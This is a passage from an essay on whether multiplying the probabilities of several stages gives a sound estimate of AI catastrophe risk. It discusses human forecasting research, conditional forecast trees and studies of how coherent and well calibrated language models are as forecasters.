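In their 2009 review, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe add that participants with more coherent forecasts were not significantly better calibrated. A 1994 study of snooker forecasts also found no relationship between coherence and calibration. Wright, Bolger and Rowe point out that decomposition helps only if the estimates of the parts are unbiased, because combining them magnifies any systematic error. They also suggest that the researchers may have divided the questions in a way that didn't suit the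 people answering. Carlsmith's reviewers likewise had to use his six stages rather than their own.

The students tested by Kleinmuntz and colleagues became more accurate by using conditional probabilities, but their method averaged probabilities instead of multiplying them. The 1988 study tested something closer to a chained product, and its results favour neither method.

A study of ordinary forecasting questions is weak evidence about a six-stage chain for a rare event. Even a much larger study might not detect the errors that matter for AI risk. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true probability is 10%, a forecast of 5% worsens the expected score by only 0.05², or 0.0025. That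 difference would reach twice its standard error only with about 600 independent questions of this kind. A method could therefore score well on ordinary questions and still halve or double every small probability.

### When some stages have been settled

A stage can come true long before anyone knows whether the whole chain will. Suppose we take Carlsmith's first two premises as true, so that the advanced systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them. His 2021 figures for the other four stages leave:

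40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%

Someone who shared his 2021 views and then learned only that the first two premises were true should put the risk at 9.9%. If they estimate 30% instead, this suggests that their probabilities for the later stages were too low, perhaps because they hadn't fully imagined a world in which such systems exist. The first two probabilities can't explain the difference, since they are no longer part of the calculation.

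Carlsmith's 2022 revision leads to a different prediction. Assuming he still gave the first two premises 65% and 80%, a total above 10% implies a risk above 19% if both are true. An estimate near 10% today would fit his original chain, and one near 20% would fit his revised judgment. His recent "double-digit" figure is compatible with both, and it was for a different event.

The difficulty is that people who learn that a stage came true also learn how and when it did. If the systems arrive decades before 2070, developers will have had less time to make them safe, but there will be more time for something to go wrong before the deadline. People will also have seen how well safety methods work on earlier systems and how governments respond to accidents. Any of this could justify moving from 9.9% to 30%, or down to 3%. The people betting on Trump in March 2016 likewise had information that Silver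 lacked when he made his original forecast.

Comparing revisions across many unrelated chains would help separate the explanations. If the original conditional probabilities were right, upward and downward revisions should roughly cancel out. If people had failed to imagine the earlier successes fully, most revisions should be upward. Asking more people about the same AI chain wouldn't help in the same way, because they would all have seen the same news.

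### Conditional forecasts

It helps to have forecasters write down beforehand how an event would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risks, collected such forecasts between May 2022 and October 2023. It interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of AI risk, then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*).

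Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then gave the probability of each event. They also forecast how their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 would change if the event happened, and if it didn't. They would learn most from the question about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people failing to respond effectively, which is roughly the situation at Carlsmith's fifth stage.

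The researchers wanted to find informative questions, but the same forecasts can be checked for coherence. If X is extinction and C is one of the 75 events:

P(X) = P(X given C) × P(C) + P(X given not C) × P(not C)

For example, a forecaster might put extinction at 17%, which was the experts' average, and give some warning event a 20% chance. If the event would raise their estimate to 34%, its absence has to lower the estimate to 12.75%. A forecaster who would go up to 34% after the event but stay at 17% without it is committed to an overall probability of 20.4%, which contradicts their original 17%.

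Unlike a chained product, this check can't omit routes to extinction, because every future either contains the event or doesn't. Any mismatch between the calculated and direct estimates therefore means the forecaster's answers are incoherent. With 75 events, each forecaster's answers provide 75 ways to calculate the same probability of extinction. If the calculated figures scatter around the direct estimate, random error may explain the mismatches, but if nearly all are higher, bias is probably lowering the direct estimate or raising the calculated figures.

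The check has to use individual answers, because group averages needn't be consistent with one another. For a diagram of the experts' views, for example, the researchers multiplied the group's average of 17% by the average factor by which each event would change people's estimates. Even individual answers would be very noisy, because the forecasters made some of them very quickly. A forecaster who knows the formula can also calculate the last number from the others, as Carlsmith's reviewers probably did for their overall estimates.

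### Language models as forecasters

Researchers can ask the same language model for the probability of each stage and for the overall probability, using a new session for each question so that no answer influences another. This is harder with people, because someone who has just multiplied six probabilities can't forget the result before giving an overall estimate. Researchers can also repeat the test with the model on thousands of questions whose answers they know.

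The best AI forecasters are good enough to make the comparison interesting. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reported a system that matched superforecasters on a standard set of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a mid-2026 essay, judged the best systems and the best people too close to tell apart, but noted that there is much less evidence about how well they predict strange events far in the future.

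In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested what is in effect a three-stage chain. They asked models for the probability of one event, of a second given the first, and of a third given both, and separately for the probability of all three together. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed this check on 30% of question sets taken from forecasting websites and 54% of those based on news articles. A model failed if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% probability and its opposite 60%.

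Models that did better on this check also tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation of roughly 0.75 on both sets of questions. But adjusting a smaller model's forecasts to be more coherent on other checks didn't reliably make them more accurate. This resembles the result for people, whose coherence and calibration were largely unrelated. The score measures the size of an inconsistency but not its direction, so it doesn't show whether the products were usually too low. The researchers released the questions, outcomes and forecasts, so someone could check this by scoring the products and the direct estimates separately.

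In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured the direction of the gap between direct and calculated estimates. Potash gave seven models short sets of records, such as how often a news source had been right before. In separate sessions, each model estimated the probability of a claim directly and the parts needed to calculate it, using the same identity as for the conditional forecasts. Every question had an exact correct answer. The gaps below are in log odds, and a positive gap means the direct estimates were higher on average.

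| Model | Average size of gap | Average direction | Less accurate estimate when the two clearly disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | −0.01 | Too few cases |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | +0.01 | Too few cases |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | +0.08 | Calculated |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | +0.05 | Direct, slightly |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | Direct |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | −0.07 | About equal |
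| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | +0.14 | Calculated |

Haiku behaved as critics of chained estimates would expect. Its direct estimates tended to be higher than the calculated ones, and where the two clearly disagreed, the calculated ones were further from the truth. Gemini's direct estimates tended to be lower than those calculated from its own parts, and were usually less accurate. Since two models differed like this on identical questions, it is risky to assume that the gaps in people's estimates all have the same cause.

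Potash also reworded some questions to see which gaps were random. GLM and Gemini had gaps of the same average size, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero when the wording changed, while Gemini's persisted. The experiment used a weighted average instead of a product, and its correct answers were all between 10% and 90%, so it tests the general method better than it tests a chained estimate of a 5% risk.

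### Whether the models make human mistakes

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4 and three other models about 24 pairs of events and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. The sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as sums of people's answers do. One explanation they favoured is that each answer starts from a value in the middle of the scale and stays too close to it, so the errors build up when a sum adds more probabilities than it subtracts.

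Alur and colleagues found a similar pull toward 50% in newer models, which often gave about 60% when they should have given 85%. This would make a chained product far too low, because five stages at 85% multiply to 44%, but five at 60% multiply to 7.8%. The same pull would hardly change a direct estimate of 44%, which is already near 50%. A model with this bias would therefore show the gap that Yudkowsky described, for much the same reason.

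Models are also sensitive to irrelevant numbers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, had 15 models forecast stock returns, with one question per session. For the model they studied most closely, GPT-OSS-120B, incoherence increased when the request mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and increased more when the user offered a gut feeling of 70%. Answers were also less coherent when questions involved two stocks together. Asking all 14 questions about a stock's next-day return at once removed nearly all the incoherence, much as seeing their own estimates helped some of the students with the marbles. Random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

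The classic conjunction fallacy is less common in recent models. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five of them broke the conjunction rule in 0% to 10% of English test items. But the famous problems may have been in a model's training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev the original version of a problem like the Linda problem and an edited version, 500 times each. Jev answered the original correctly every time and the edited version incorrectly every time. Researchers testing a model's judgments about AI catastrophe should use unfamiliar questions, because a correct answer to the Linda problem doesn't show that the model will avoid the fallacy elsewhere.

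### Whether splitting questions makes models more accurate

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 additions to a basic prompt on four models and 100 questions. Telling a model to break the event into components made its Brier score 0.007 worse, which could easily be chance. Telling it to use Bayesian reasoning, updating a starting probability with each piece of evidence, made the score 0.030 worse, a difference too large to dismiss. In a second study, a prompt that asked for odds conditional on related statements also made forecasts worse. Most of the models were from 2024, and newer ones may handle such instructions better.

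*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. For each of 500 questions, an AI system wrote three to five smaller questions, researched them and forecast the answers. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question using this material, and its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. But the extra research was done two days later and may have found newer information. Nobody multiplied the smaller forecasts together, so the experiment supports thinking about the parts of a question before making a holistic judgment, which is closer to what Christiano does than to Carlsmith's calculation.

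AI systems can also double-count factors that depend on each other. The forecasting system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) adjusts a starting probability for several factors and merges any it finds to overlap, which it did for 43% of events. Without this check, the system made larger adjustments, and its forecasts were more overconfident and less accurate. Harms found the same double counting in Bentham's Bulldog's case for AI safety.

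A model may also choose the wrong parts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the factual questions on which their forecasts of basketball games and news events would disagree. The researchers then compared many separate forecasts to find the real disagreements. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the questions had been randomly shuffled between them. If people are similar, the stages someone writes down may have little to do with what drives their holistic estimate, and comparing that estimate with the chained product won't show where the two conflict.

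Asking a model to forecast through a story can make the forecast less accurate. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) gave models the same news articles but asked for a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome, instead of a direct forecast. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. The experiment changed the whole format of the answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of added detail, but it is a reason not to trust a forecast more just because it comes as a convincing story.

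For AI catastrophe itself, new sessions don't remove every anchor. Current models have probably read Carlsmith's report and many other people's estimates during training, so their holistic answers may echo published figures. A model trained only on text from before 2021 would avoid this, if it were capable enough to forecast well. It would also allow a cleaner version of the test with settled stages. Researchers could tell it only that Carlsmith's first two premises had come true, then see whether its new estimate matched the one implied by its earlier probabilities.
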